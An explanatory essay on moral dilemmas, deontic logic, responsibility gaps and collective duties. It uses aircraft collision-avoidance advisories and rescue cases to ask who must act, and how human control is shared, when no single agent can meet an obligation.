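# Moral dilemmas, obligations without an agent, and human control over autonomous sociotechnical systems

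## What a moral dilemma, an obligation and human control are

A moral dilemma is a conflict between two obligations in which the person who has them can meet only one, and neither obligation cancels the other. Human control over an autonomous system is people's power to decide and change what the system does when it can act without their continuous direction. Moral philosophers have long studied dilemmas, and the question of control arose later, as engineers automated tasks that people used to do by hand. The two subjects overlap wherever someone has a duty that depends on what a machine does, as in an airliner's cockpit.

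Suppose an air traffic controller tells a pilot to descend, and at almost the same moment the aircraft's collision-avoidance system signals a climb. This system (called ACAS in regulations, and also known as TCAS) is a safety net against mid-air collisions. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when each will pass closest. If one is about to pass too close, the system displays a resolution advisory, which is an instruction about the aircraft's vertical path. *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to its member states, attaches 1997 training material that puts the advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

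EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air-traffic organisation, described such a conflict in an encounter between an Airbus A320 and a Boeing 737. One crew had an advisory to climb and an instruction from the controller to descend, while the other crew had the reverse. Both crews followed their advisories and told the controller, and at the closest point the aircraft were 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart. Such a conflict can arise without anyone being careless. According to ICAO's operating procedures, controllers do not know of an advisory unless the pilot reports it, so they may contradict it unknowingly.

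Aviation rules now rank the two orders. The pilot must obey the controller until an advisory appears, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22*, and must then follow the advisory. The British rule, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, makes one exception, when following the advisory would jeopardise the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from others that its manoeuvre affects. The controller becomes responsible again on acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its clearance or giving it a new one. States did not always agree on the ranking. FlightGlobal reported that a collision over southern Germany in July 2002 had exposed differences in what they told their pilots.

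With the ranking in place, the pilot faces no moral dilemma in the sense above, because the advisory overrides the controller's instruction. The case is harder if the pilot reports the advisory and then finds that following it would endanger the aircraft. Under the rule, the pilot no longer has to climb, and the controller stopped being responsible for keeping the aircraft apart when the pilot reported the advisory. The two aircraft are still converging. International rules leave the pilot in command responsible for whatever action will best avert a collision, and the other crew, which has its own advisory, may be able to do enough alone. But if neither crew has a manoeuvre that would work, the collision ought to be averted even though nobody in the air or on the ground can avert it.

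This raises the questions of whether an obligation can remain when nobody can fulfill it, and who should control a system of this kind so that nobody is left with such an obligation.

### Obligations and those who bear them

An obligation is a requirement on someone to do something or to refrain from it. The pilot's legal duty to follow the advisory is based on a moral duty to protect the people on board, which would apply even without regulation. Philosophers also distinguish a pro tanto obligation, which gives a real reason to act but can be outweighed, from what a person ought to do all things considered. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch creates a pro tanto obligation, but the need to save someone from drowning would outweigh it.

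*A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) allows that someone who breaks a promise to save a life may still owe an explanation, an apology or an effort to compensate, but denies that this residue of the overridden obligation is enough to show a genuine moral dilemma. The paper also sets aside epistemic dilemmas, which are hard because of what the person does not know. A pilot with contradictory orders and no rule for ranking them would face an epistemic dilemma, because one manoeuvre is probably the safe one but the pilot cannot tell which.

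Only a moral agent can bear a moral obligation. A moral agent is a being or organised group that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and be answerable for doing so. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, an article on international relations, says this requires the capacities to deliberate, to understand one's actions and their probable outcomes, to evaluate one's reasons, and to act on the result. A moral agent need not be morally good, so a murderer can be one. Erskine notes that to have a duty to perform a particular act, a moral agent must also have the specific competence the act requires and the freedom to perform it, which a lack of resources or a force beyond the agent's control may remove. The pilot with no safe manoeuvre is still a moral agent but lacks this freedom.

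Organisations can qualify too. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, a philosophical article on harms that groups cause, uses as its criterion a group-level decision-making procedure, distinct from the ones members use to decide for themselves. An airline has such a procedure, but polluters as a group do not, even though their combined effect is large.

Philosophers dispute whether machines can be moral agents. Erskine holds that current machines are tools of the people and states that use them, because they lack "reflexive autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) reports that most philosophers would not call current computers moral agents if the term meant that people could hold them morally responsible. It also describes a dissenting proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that some artificial agents are accountable without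 being responsible, like a dog that its owner may correct for damaging something.

### Responsibility forwards and backwards

Responsibility can be forward-looking or backward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility is what someone must now see to, while backward-looking responsibility is what others may blame them for or ask them to answer for. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a passer-by who sees a person drowning has a forward-looking responsibility to attempt a rescue and, if they refuse, backward-looking responsibility for refusing. According to the same entry, backward-looking responsibility depends, on most accounts, on a causal link to the outcome, some ability to foresee it, and a free choice.

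The two directions often go together and are easy to confuse, but an example in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) separates them. A scientist carrying a tube of toxin gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops the tube, and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her for the stumble. Her post also gave her duties, such as making sure that the room was properly sealed and the tubes had no cracks. She had those duties before the accident and would have had them even if it had never happened.

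Much of the literature on machines concerns the backward-looking side. A responsibility gap is a case in which a harm seems to call for a responsible party but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes it as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can attribute to anyone and how much robust intuitions suggest somebody should bear. A gap therefore requires more than difficulty in finding the culprit. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, several people had contributed, including the ship's designers and a crew member who left doors open. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this as a case in which there is plenty of responsibility but it is very hard to apportion. The chapter denies that autonomous systems necessarily create a responsibility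 gap, while others affirm that they do.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of teams of people and robot swarms in crisis management, describes a forward-looking gap alongside the gaps in blame and explanation. In this "active responsibility gap", no human is sufficiently aware, capable or motivated to prevent the harm.

### What "agency gap" means

"Agency gap" has no settled meaning. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) uses it for a mismatch between the initiative a writing assistant takes and the learner's abilities, and treats the idea as emerging. Related terms are not much more settled. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports that "responsibility gap" and "responsibility void" are used for the same thing, and that both appear in separate debates about machines, groups and decision procedures.

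In what follows, an agency gap is a case in which something morally ought to happen but no moral agent could be required to bring it about. The definition is forward-looking, so a harm that no one is to blame for need not involve an agency gap. Somebody may still have a duty to repair it. An active responsibility gap need not involve an agency gap either. For example, an engineer who knows about a fault but lacks the motivation to fix it still has a duty to do so.

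The nearest established idea is the collective duty gap. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* introduces it with the Air New Zealand flight that struck Mount Erebus in 1979, killing 257 people. The official inquiry attributed the mistake behind the crash less to individuals than to the airline's administrative procedures. The airline as a group caused a harm that needs a remedy, but no member did anything serious enough to owe that remedy personally. This is not an agency gap as defined above, because the airline is an agent and others can demand that it act. Climate change comes closer to an agency gap, because "polluters" have no procedure for making decisions as a group.

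There may be no real case that meets the definition. According to the principle that "ought" implies "can", an agent is obliged to do something only if the agent is able to do it. Anyone who accepts this principle has reason to doubt that an obligation still exists once everyone who might have had it is unable to act.

### Autonomous machines in sociotechnical systems

ACAS does not prevent collisions by itself. It cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder, and it fails if it loses the signal from the barometric altimeter. ICAO told states that its value depends on flight crews and controllers performing their procedures correctly. Aircraft are kept apart by a sociotechnical system, which is a set of people, devices, rules and institutions that together produce an outcome. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also treats the human-swarm team as a sociotechnical system, one that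 includes training regimes and organisational roles. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on designing AI systems for human responsibility, also includes policy and law. The system's boundary depends on the question being asked. An inquiry into one near miss might cover only two cockpits and a control room, but an inquiry into why states trained their pilots differently would have to look beyond them.

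Engineers call a component of such a system autonomous when it acts without continuous human input. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, refer instead to a relatively low dependence on direct human control. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) adopts a definition on which the system functions "with minimal or no human intervention after deployment". Autonomy is a matter of degree. ACAS selects an advisory on its own, but in the case described above a pilot then flies the manoeuvre. The software behind Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, is more autonomous, since it allocates tasks to workers, checks the results and handles the payment.

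A person has moral autonomy if they act on their own thoughts and motives and can govern their behaviour by them. Battaglia uses control theory to compare this with engineering autonomy and finds that the two differ deeply. Moral autonomy is a condition of moral agency, while engineering autonomy describes what a system can do in operation. The Mechanical Turk software has a good deal of engineering autonomy, but that is no reason to think it could owe a worker an apology. A prisoner under constant guard has little scope to act unaided but still has moral autonomy.

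### Three places where control can sit

People can control a system at different times and from different positions. Design is choosing, before use, what the system responds to and what it can do. The designers of ACAS limited its advisories to vertical movement, made paired units coordinate, and gave ground-proximity warnings priority over collision advisories. Operation is running, supervising or overriding a system while it acts, as the crew and the controller do. Oversight is setting a system's limits before it acts, inspecting what it did, and having the power to stop or change it. ICAO exercised oversight when it asked states to make sure that airlines wrote the right response into their manuals, trained crews in it and tested them on it.

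Usage differs here too. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes two forms of oversight, in which a human is either "in the loop", taking part in decisions, or "on the loop", supervising them. By the definitions above, both are operators, because they act while the system is acting.

Control over a machine can shift from its operators to its designers, even while people still monitor it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes public offices that have automated decisions on student loans, benefits and speeding tickets. Officials who once met citizens and used their own judgment now have little discretion, and the managers and computer experts who turn policy into algorithms have more.

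A person can also hold a position without being able to do anything in it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that a nominal supervisor closes none of the gaps it describes, and it borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for the operator who absorbs blame for failures that a wider arrangement produced. The same test therefore applies to obligations and to control, since giving a duty to someone who cannot carry it out does not yet allocate it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the best-known account of what real control would require. The system must respond to human reasons (tracking), and some human must be properly placed to answer for it (tracing).

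### The order of the questions

Someone who suspects an agency gap must first determine whether the underlying conflict is a real dilemma or one in which the weightier obligation is hard to see. If a duty remains, the next step is to find who bears it, which may be an organisation or several people who would first have to organise themselves. People may also have been able to change the options beforehand, which is the aim of responsible innovation, the practice of steering research and design by moral values from the start. Whether a machine may make the choice depends on which options remain after that. If the choice is delegated, the next question is what human control requires. Dividing control among designers, operators and overseers comes last, because people can't sensibly share out a duty until they know what it requires and who can meet it.

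## Judging whether a conflict of obligations is a real dilemma

Many conflicts between duties are not real dilemmas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* collects the distinctions philosophers use to tell which ones are. In some conflicts, one duty overrides the other. In others, the agent doesn't know which duty is weightier, or created the conflict by doing something wrong. If none of this applies, both duties stand and the agent will fail to meet one of them whatever they do. Many philosophers deny that this ever happens.

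### Overriding, ignorance and fault

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. The borrower ought to return what he borrowed and ought to protect people from harm, and for now he cannot do both. But protecting people is clearly more important here, and he can return the weapon when the friend is no longer a threat. He does nothing wrong by keeping it until then, so his obligations conflict but do not create a real dilemma.

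A fixed ranking of rules can settle some conflicts, as it did when aviation authorities ranked the collision advisory above the controller's instruction. The philosopher W. D. Ross explained in 1930 why this will not work for morality in general. Preventing a grave harm matters more than keeping a promise, but preventing a mild harm may not justify breaking a very important promise. Most pairs of moral rules have no fixed order, so someone has to weigh the duties in each case.

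The duties in Jean-Paul Sartre's example are harder to weigh. A student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 wanted to join the Free French forces, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. He may just not know the consequences of his choice. If he knew that he would make a difference to the war, he ought to go, and if he knew that he would make almost none, he ought to stay. Or knowing the consequences may not settle the question, because the two duties are equally weighty or too different to compare. Nair's *Moral Dilemmas* describes duties that are too different to compare as having incommensurable importance.

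Sartre's story does not settle which description is right, which limits its value as evidence. A believer in dilemmas may challenge a sceptic to say what the student should do. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, replies that the sceptic does not have to answer. Historians sometimes have evidence for two conflicting hypotheses and cannot tell which is correct, but they do not conclude that there is no correct one.

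People can also bring a conflict on themselves. A man who makes two promises he knows are incompatible will have to break one. McConnell doesn't count such cases as "genuine" dilemmas, because the man had to do something wrong to get into his predicament, so it reveals no incoherence in morality. Thomas Hill, a Kantian philosopher, insists that morality must still tell the man how to act from that point on. Hill's point is more useful to someone who has to make the decision, because establishing fault helps to assign blame but doesn't tell the man which promise to keep.

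In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. She did nothing to cause the conflict, and ignorance does not explain it either. Her duties to the two children come from the same rule, and a rule cannot override itself. Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) used a similar but milder case, in which someone has made two equally important promises and can keep only one.

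Opponents of dilemmas reply that Sophie has a single disjunctive obligation, to save one child or the other, and meets it whichever she saves. This reply suits a donor who can afford to support only one of several worthy charities and does no wrong by picking one. It suits Sophie's case less well, because she faces a prohibition dilemma, in which every available option is forbidden. Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that a breach causes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If two such requirements can conflict, Sophie is not innocent merely because she meets one of them.

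Sophie's case is therefore the best candidate for a real dilemma, but people who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether she does wrong. Those who deny that real dilemmas exist can also draw on deontic logic, the logic of obligation.

### The argument from agglomeration

Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives a convenient example. Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another friend at the gym at seven, and the two places are far apart. Let A be going to the airport at seven and B going to the gym at seven. OA means that Mary ought, all things considered, to do A. The sign ◊ stands for what is possible in practice, and ¬ means "not". The argument runs as follows:

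1. OA (she ought to go to the airport)
2. OB (she ought to go to the gym)
3. ¬◊(A and B) (she cannot do both)
4. If OA and OB, then O(A and B) (agglomeration)
5. O(A and B) (from 1, 2 and 4)
6. If O(A and B), then ◊(A and B) ("ought" implies "can")
7. ¬O(A and B) (from 3 and 6)

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. The first three lines are just the assumption that Mary is in a dilemma, so either that assumption or at least one of the two principles is false.

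Both principles are plausible. If Mary had promised to be at the airport at ten instead, she could go to the gym first, and it would be natural to conclude that she ought to do both. Nair supports "ought" implies "can" by appealing to how we give advice. The principle explains why it would be bad advice to tell someone that she ought to draw a square circle, since the advice is certain to be false.

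### The argument from deontic closure

A separate argument relies on two other principles instead. Deontic closure is the principle that if doing one thing necessarily involves doing another, then whoever ought to do the first ought to do the second. Deontic consistency is the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. In the lines below, □ means that something is necessary given how the physical world is.

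1. OA
2. OB
3. ¬◊(A and B)
4. □(if B, then ¬A) (from 3)
5. If □(if B, then ¬A), then if OB, O¬A (closure)
6. O¬A (from 2, 4 and 5)
7. If OA, then ¬O¬A (deontic consistency)
8. ¬O¬A (from 1 and 7)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Mary ought to go to the airport, but she also ought to go to the gym. Since going to the gym means not going to the airport, it follows that she ought not to go to the airport.

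Without line 7 there would be no contradiction, because the negation of "Mary ought to go" is "it is not the case that Mary ought to go", not "Mary ought not to go". The argument therefore relies heavily on deontic consistency, which has strong support. It follows from two simpler principles, that whatever is obligatory is permissible and that whatever is permissible is not forbidden, so anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one of them. E. J. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, admitted that a deontic logic without it would retain only truisms and paradoxes.

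According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the debate has been about agglomeration and "ought" implies "can", perhaps because of an influential essay by Bernard Williams. The entry considers this odd, since closure and consistency are more plausibly true by virtue of what "ought" means. Anyone defending dilemmas must still find a way out of both arguments.

### The cost of giving up "ought" implies "can"

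Lemmon and Roger Trigg took dilemmas to be counterexamples to the principle that "ought" implies "can". On this view, Mary ought to be in both places at seven even though nobody could be. A defender of the view needs a reason to doubt the principle other than the dilemmas themselves, or each side will only be asserting its position.

In 1984 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong challenged the principle that "ought" implies "can" with a case that Beirlaen recounts. Adams ought to meet Brown in a bar at five and has to leave work by half past four to get there, but he stays at work. After half past four he cannot meet Brown at five, so if "ought" implies "can", he no longer has to. People could then escape their duties by making themselves unable to perform them. Beirlaen answers that someone who does this on purpose is not behaving in the rational way that morality presupposes, but this does not explain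 what has happened to Adams's duty. A better answer is to attach a time to the obligation. Adams did wrong at half past four, when he ought to have left and could have. He now owes Brown a telephone call and an apology, and he can do both.

Giving up "ought" implies "can" is the only solution that leaves someone with an impossible obligation, and Nair describes a further problem with it. Suppose Mary ought to do both A and B, which is impossible. Then there is no possible case in which she does both without also robbing the gym. So doing both trivially "necessitates" robbing the gym, and by closure she ought to rob it. The same reasoning makes every act obligatory. Avoiding this result requires weakening closure too. Sinnott-Armstrong (1987), in *Moral Dilemmas and ‘Ought and Ought Not’*, notes that one could apply closure only to possible acts, but he calls this restriction ad hoc unless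 there is an independent reason for it.

### The cost of giving up agglomeration

Williams (1965), in *Ethical Consistency*, rejected agglomeration, the principle that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. He thought that an agent who understands the conflict believes that he ought to do "each of them", but not that he ought to do both. Since the agent can do either one but not both, no obligation requires the impossible, and "ought" still implies "can".

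Williams held that circumstances, not logic, create the conflict. He applied this to Agamemnon, the Greek commander who learns that he must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail for Troy. Agamemnon seems to be in a position where he both ought and ought not to kill her. Williams redescribed the case as two duties, to further the expedition and to refrain from the killing. Agamemnon could have met both if a goddess had not been delaying the ships.

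Without agglomeration, however, some ordinary reasoning no longer works. In an example from the logician John Horty, Smith ought by law to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. The natural conclusion is that he ought to perform alternative service. The standard derivation combines the two obligations before drawing that conclusion, so anyone who rejects agglomeration entirely cannot use it.

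Beirlaen therefore proposes that two obligations combine only when the agent can fulfil both. Smith can fulfil both of his, so the inference is valid, while Mary's stay separate because she cannot fulfil both. Sinnott-Armstrong had already considered a similar rule and said it would be ad hoc without independent justification. Beirlaen has at least some justification, because if conflicts come from circumstances, it makes sense to check the circumstances before combining obligations.

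The restricted rule is still unsafe when combined with the strong form of closure in the argument above. Mary ought to go to the airport, so by closure she ought to go to the airport or insult a stranger, because going to the airport is one way of doing that. She ought to go to the gym, so by closure she ought not to go to the airport. She can satisfy both new obligations, so Beirlaen's rule combines them, but the only way to satisfy them together is to insult a stranger.

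This derivation fails if closure covers only what follows by logic, since distance keeps Mary from being in both places. The same limit blocks the closure argument against dilemmas at line 5. But a duty to be at the airport at seven would then no longer imply a duty to leave in time, because leaving in time is physically but not logically necessary for being there. Beirlaen leaves the details of the logic for later work, so it is not yet clear whether his rule can avoid all such problems. In *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, Matchett (2011) replies that even the most sophisticated deontic logic will overlook much of everyday moral reasoning.

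### Can an act be both obligatory and forbidden?

Bas van Fraassen (1973) also gave up agglomeration, in a logic that explained obligations in terms of commands. According to McConnell, he accepted closure, so he could not also accept deontic consistency. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* cites van Fraassen in explaining how a defender of dilemmas might do without that principle, by treating permission as relative to a set of considerations. Enlisting is permissible relative to the student's duty to resist aggression and forbidden relative to his duty to his mother, so it is not both permissible and forbidden from any single point of view.

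Sinnott-Armstrong thinks this conflict between "ought" and "ought not" is probably the strongest argument against dilemmas, and he answers it with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Grice observed that people convey more than their words mean, because listeners expect a speaker to supply the relevant information. If a friend tells Sophie only that she ought to save her son, she will assume that nothing equally strong forbids it. But the friend can cancel that assumption by adding that she ought just as much to save her daughter. If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, "ought" seems to imply "permitted" because of what listeners assume, and the implication is not part of the word's meaning.

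His explanation works only for one sense of "ought". He counts a situation as a dilemma when no other requirement overrides either of the conflicting ones. McConnell uses "ought" for what the agent should do all things considered, and the implication is much harder to cancel in that sense. Sayre-McCord concludes that the dispute is really about whether defenders of dilemmas have changed the subject from obligation to something else, and that neither side can settle this by insisting on principles the other rejects.

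Philosophers also disagree about how much a logic of obligation may decide. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, describes a popular view that such a logic should be neutral between ethical theories. If so, a logic that rules out dilemmas is defective, since serious ethical theories allow them. Nair rejects neutrality, but he also denies that logic has priority over ethics and thinks that both must be judged by the same evidence. On either view, the two derivations show what else a person must give up to say that Sophie is in a dilemma, but they do not by themselves prove that she isn't in one.

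### Whether the rules themselves are inconsistent

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory would not generate dilemmas. Marcus argued that a theory could generate them and still be consistent. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if, in some possible world, people could obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. Defence lawyers, for example, have to keep their clients' confidences and also have to tell the court if a client commits perjury. These rules often conflict, but they would not in a world where clients never lied under oath. By contrast, Williams imagined a man who could not meet his supposed obligations in any possible world, because he thinks that he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting.

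Sayre-McCord points out that a dilemma also doesn't require competing principles. Even a morality with the single rule "always keep your promises" would put Mary in a dilemma.

Marcus's definition answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied. A theory that recommends two incompatible actions does not single out one to take, and guiding action is one of the main reasons for having a moral theory. Marcus concluded that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions to make such conflicts rarer.

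### Regret, guilt and what remains owed

Logic poses problems for the view that real dilemmas exist, and the best-known argument for that view appeals to the emotions. Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. When someone discovers that two beliefs conflict and gives one up, they have no reason to go on regretting the rejected belief. A desire that loses out to another can persist, and Williams thought that moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he also held that rationality requires people to see conflicts of belief as something that can ultimately be eliminated, but does not require them to see ethical conflicts that way.

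Moral residue is what remains owed or rightly regretted after one of the conflicting obligations has gone unmet. Sartre's student will probably feel guilty about leaving his mother if he enlists, or about not fighting if he stays. The guilt seems appropriate in both cases. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he does wrong whichever he chooses, so the dilemma is real.

McConnell replies that the student's feeling may be regret. Regret is appropriate whenever something good is lost or something bad happens, even if nobody could have prevented it. An army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating a leg with too little anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain but has no reason to think that she did wrong. Remorse and guilt, unlike regret, involve the belief that one has done wrong. So insisting that the student should feel guilt assumes that he did wrong, which is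 what the argument was supposed to prove.

Nair points out that this reply works only if the belief in wrongdoing is what distinguishes guilt from the other unpleasant feelings people have about their own actions. If guilt can be identified in another way, one could first establish that the student should feel guilty and then infer that he did wrong.

Another objection holds however guilt is identified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Bill, who is driving safely when a seven-year-old boy on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen the boy coming, but he feels something like guilt. Most people would understand this, and would find it strange if he calmly said he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. Yet Bill did nothing wrong. If guilt can be an understandable and fitting response to an innocent act, the student's guilt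 does not show that he did wrong either.

The same is true of the apology or amends that people may owe even when they were right to break a promise. In Simon Blackburn's example, a coach who rightly picks one player may still encourage and advise the player she left out, although her duties never conflicted. Apologies and amends therefore show that somebody has suffered a loss or disappointment, which may happen with or without a dilemma.

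Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, raises a related difficulty for Williams. In his later work, Williams treated a moral obligation as one reason among others, which other considerations can defeat. Fives argues that Williams then needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. On McConnell's account, the loss of something of value could explain the regret, but this explanation would not require a dilemma.

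McConnell also offers his own argument, based on how people behave. People who face an apparent dilemma often ask for advice beforehand and wonder afterwards whether they did the right thing. If they knew the dilemma was real, they would already know that they ought to do each of the two things and will fail to do one. Their questions make sense only if they think there is one right answer. A defender of dilemmas can say that people ask because they can't tell whether their dilemma is real. McConnell responds that if this is always so, nobody has grounds for calling any particular case a real dilemma, and if it is only sometimes so, the defender must explain when seeking advice becomes irrational.

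McConnell's argument is persuasive in the case of Sartre's student, who might learn something from a friend who knew more about the war or about his mother. It is much less persuasive in the case of Sophie, who would not suppose that a wiser person could tell her which child she ought to save. If she is tormented afterwards, it need not be because she suspects that the other choice was correct. The argument supports the view that many apparent dilemmas are cases of ignorance, but it does not extend easily to perfectly symmetrical conflicts.

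### Whether a morality with dilemmas would be unfair

Sayre-McCord's objection concerns Sophie's case in particular. He thinks she is a victim and that it is a mistake to call her a wrongdoer. He also thinks a morality that condemned her whatever she did would be unfair, just as a legal system would be unfair if people broke the law no matter how they acted.

He turns this reaction into an argument. For any theory that allows dilemmas, he constructs a "fairer counterpart" that keeps all the theory's values and principles but adds one exception. When someone ought to do A and ought to do B under the original theory but cannot do both, under the counterpart they ought to do A or B. Any plausible moral theory already includes the principle that it is unfair to demand the impossible. So the original theory's own standards favour the counterpart, unless there is another reason to prefer the original.

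An obvious objection is that a better morality is not the same as a better theory of morality. People who agree on how their country's law could be fairer have not discovered that they were wrong about what the law is. Sayre-McCord accepts this for law but not for morality, because working out which moral principles are correct includes working out which ones deserve people's allegiance. Finding that one set is morally better is therefore some evidence that it is the correct set.

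Another worry is that Sophie could now settle the matter by tossing a coin. Sayre-McCord answers that "save one or the other" specifies what she must do but not how she should decide. A coin toss might show that she had not appreciated what was at stake.

Sayre-McCord concedes that the argument fails against a theory whose basic principles strictly entail conflicting duties, because the exception would remove the theory's core. Tessman's non-negotiable requirements may be principles of this kind. The argument also depends on what exactly is unfair. Blaming Sophie is clearly unfair, but someone could agree that nobody should blame her and still believe that she owed something to the child she did not save. Because Sayre-McCord builds blame and guilt into his definition of wrongdoing, his argument counts strongly against dilemmas that leave people deserving condemnation, but only weakly against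 conflicts that leave an unmet obligation and no one to condemn.

### Which obligations are left

Suppose the student enlists. If McConnell and Sayre-McCord are right, he may have met his only all-things-considered obligation, provided that enlisting was the weightier duty or that he was free to do either. If Williams is right, he had two obligations and violated one, though he could have met either. Lemmon and Trigg's view is the only one of the three on which he had an obligation he could never have met, which was to both fight and stay.

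For a moral conflict to leave someone with an obligation they cannot meet, agglomeration must therefore be true and "ought" must not imply "can". Accepting both claims is the least attractive position, because it also requires some limit on closure to prevent every act from becoming obligatory. Someone convinced that Sophie fails one of her children can keep that view without accepting both claims by restricting agglomeration, in which case Sophie violates an obligation that she could have met.

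An obligation that Sophie or the student could not discharge would still have someone to bear it, so it would not be an agency gap. The case of the converging aircraft whose crews have no safe manoeuvre left is closer to one. Neither derivation applies to that case, because the O in both stands for what a particular agent ought to do, and "the collision ought to be averted" does not name an agent. Whether averting the collision can be anyone's duty depends on who else could act, alone or by organising with others.

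## Finding who must act when no single agent can

A rescue case shows more clearly than the aircraft case who could have a duty that no one can carry out alone. A cyclist is trapped under a fallen tree when three strangers, Ruth, Omar and Lena, come along the path. Any two of them could lift the tree at little risk to themselves, but none could lift it alone. Nobody is in charge, and nobody else will pass in time to save the cyclist.

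Most people would say that the strangers have to free him, but it is hard to say who has this obligation. Neither Ruth, Omar nor Lena can free him alone. Three strangers on a path are not an organisation that can deliberate and decide, so it is not obvious that they have the obligation together either. Philosophers have defended several answers: that nobody is obliged to free him, that each stranger must help to form a group that can, that the three are obliged together without being an organised group, or that he ought to be free even though this is nobody's obligation.

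### Nobody is obliged to free him

Stephanie Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) assumes that only moral agents can have duties to act and that "ought" implies "can". Ruth is a moral agent but cannot free the cyclist. The three strangers could free him but are not, as a set, a moral agent. So nobody has a duty to free him. Someone could stop there and conclude that his death would be very bad but would violate no obligation, just as if the tree had fallen on him where nobody could reach him.

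This has an unacceptable result if all three strangers are callous and just watch. Ruth can free the cyclist only with a partner, and neither of the others is willing, so she cannot free him and is excused. If Omar had been willing, she could have saved the cyclist and would have had no excuse. The same reasoning excuses Omar and Lena, so three people who could easily have saved a life would have done nothing wrong, just because all of them were indifferent.

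A defender can answer that Ruth could still have a duty to take the steps towards freeing the cyclist that she can take alone. She can walk to the tree, call the others over and take hold of the trunk. If she does nothing, she has failed to do something she could have done. This answer preserves the principle that every obligation needs someone able to discharge it, but it also admits that the strangers face more than a bad state of affairs. Collins herself gives this answer.

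### Each stranger must help to form a group

Collins proposes that individuals in Ruth's position have *collectivisation duties*, which are duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it has the duty to free the cyclist.

A group in this sense can form quickly. In her later book, *Group Duties* (2019), Collins calls agents a "collective" when they are united under a group-level procedure for making decisions, which can be very simple. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch are a collective, even if they agree on pizza that none of them wants because each wrongly thought it would please the others. If Ruth tells Omar and Lena which end of the tree to take, and they go along with it, the three have probably become a collective too.

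Until then, the book gives each of them a *coordination duty*, a duty to act in response to the others with a view to getting the cyclist out. What the duty requires depends on the kind of group they form. If all three openly want to free him and are disposed to work together, they are a "coalition", and Ruth can take hold of the trunk assuming someone will join her. If they have no such shared goal, they are only a "combination", and she has to work out what the others will do before deciding what to do herself. Collins expects coordination duties to succeed more often in coalitions.

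Frank Hindriks's proposal is similar but puts more weight on recruiting people. *A Review of Hindriks’ “Duty to Join Forces”* (Boccacci, 2021) discusses its two phases. Each stranger must first approach the others and persuade them to help. Once enough of them are willing, they have a collective obligation to free the cyclist. Hindriks (2022) adds that when too few people are willing to contribute, someone can have a duty to recruit more. Ruth should therefore go and lift if Omar is already at the tree, but persuade someone to help if nobody has moved.

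These proposals give every stranger something he or she can do, but doing it may be pointless. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, describes a swimmer whom you, Kim and Jo could rescue only by working together. Kim and Jo would refuse to help whatever you did, but you have no evidence of that, or that a joint rescue is possible. On Collins's account, the group's ability to save the swimmer gives you a duty to signal your willingness. Björnsson finds this implausible because, if you later learned both facts, it would be odd to regret not having signalled when signalling would have achieved nothing.

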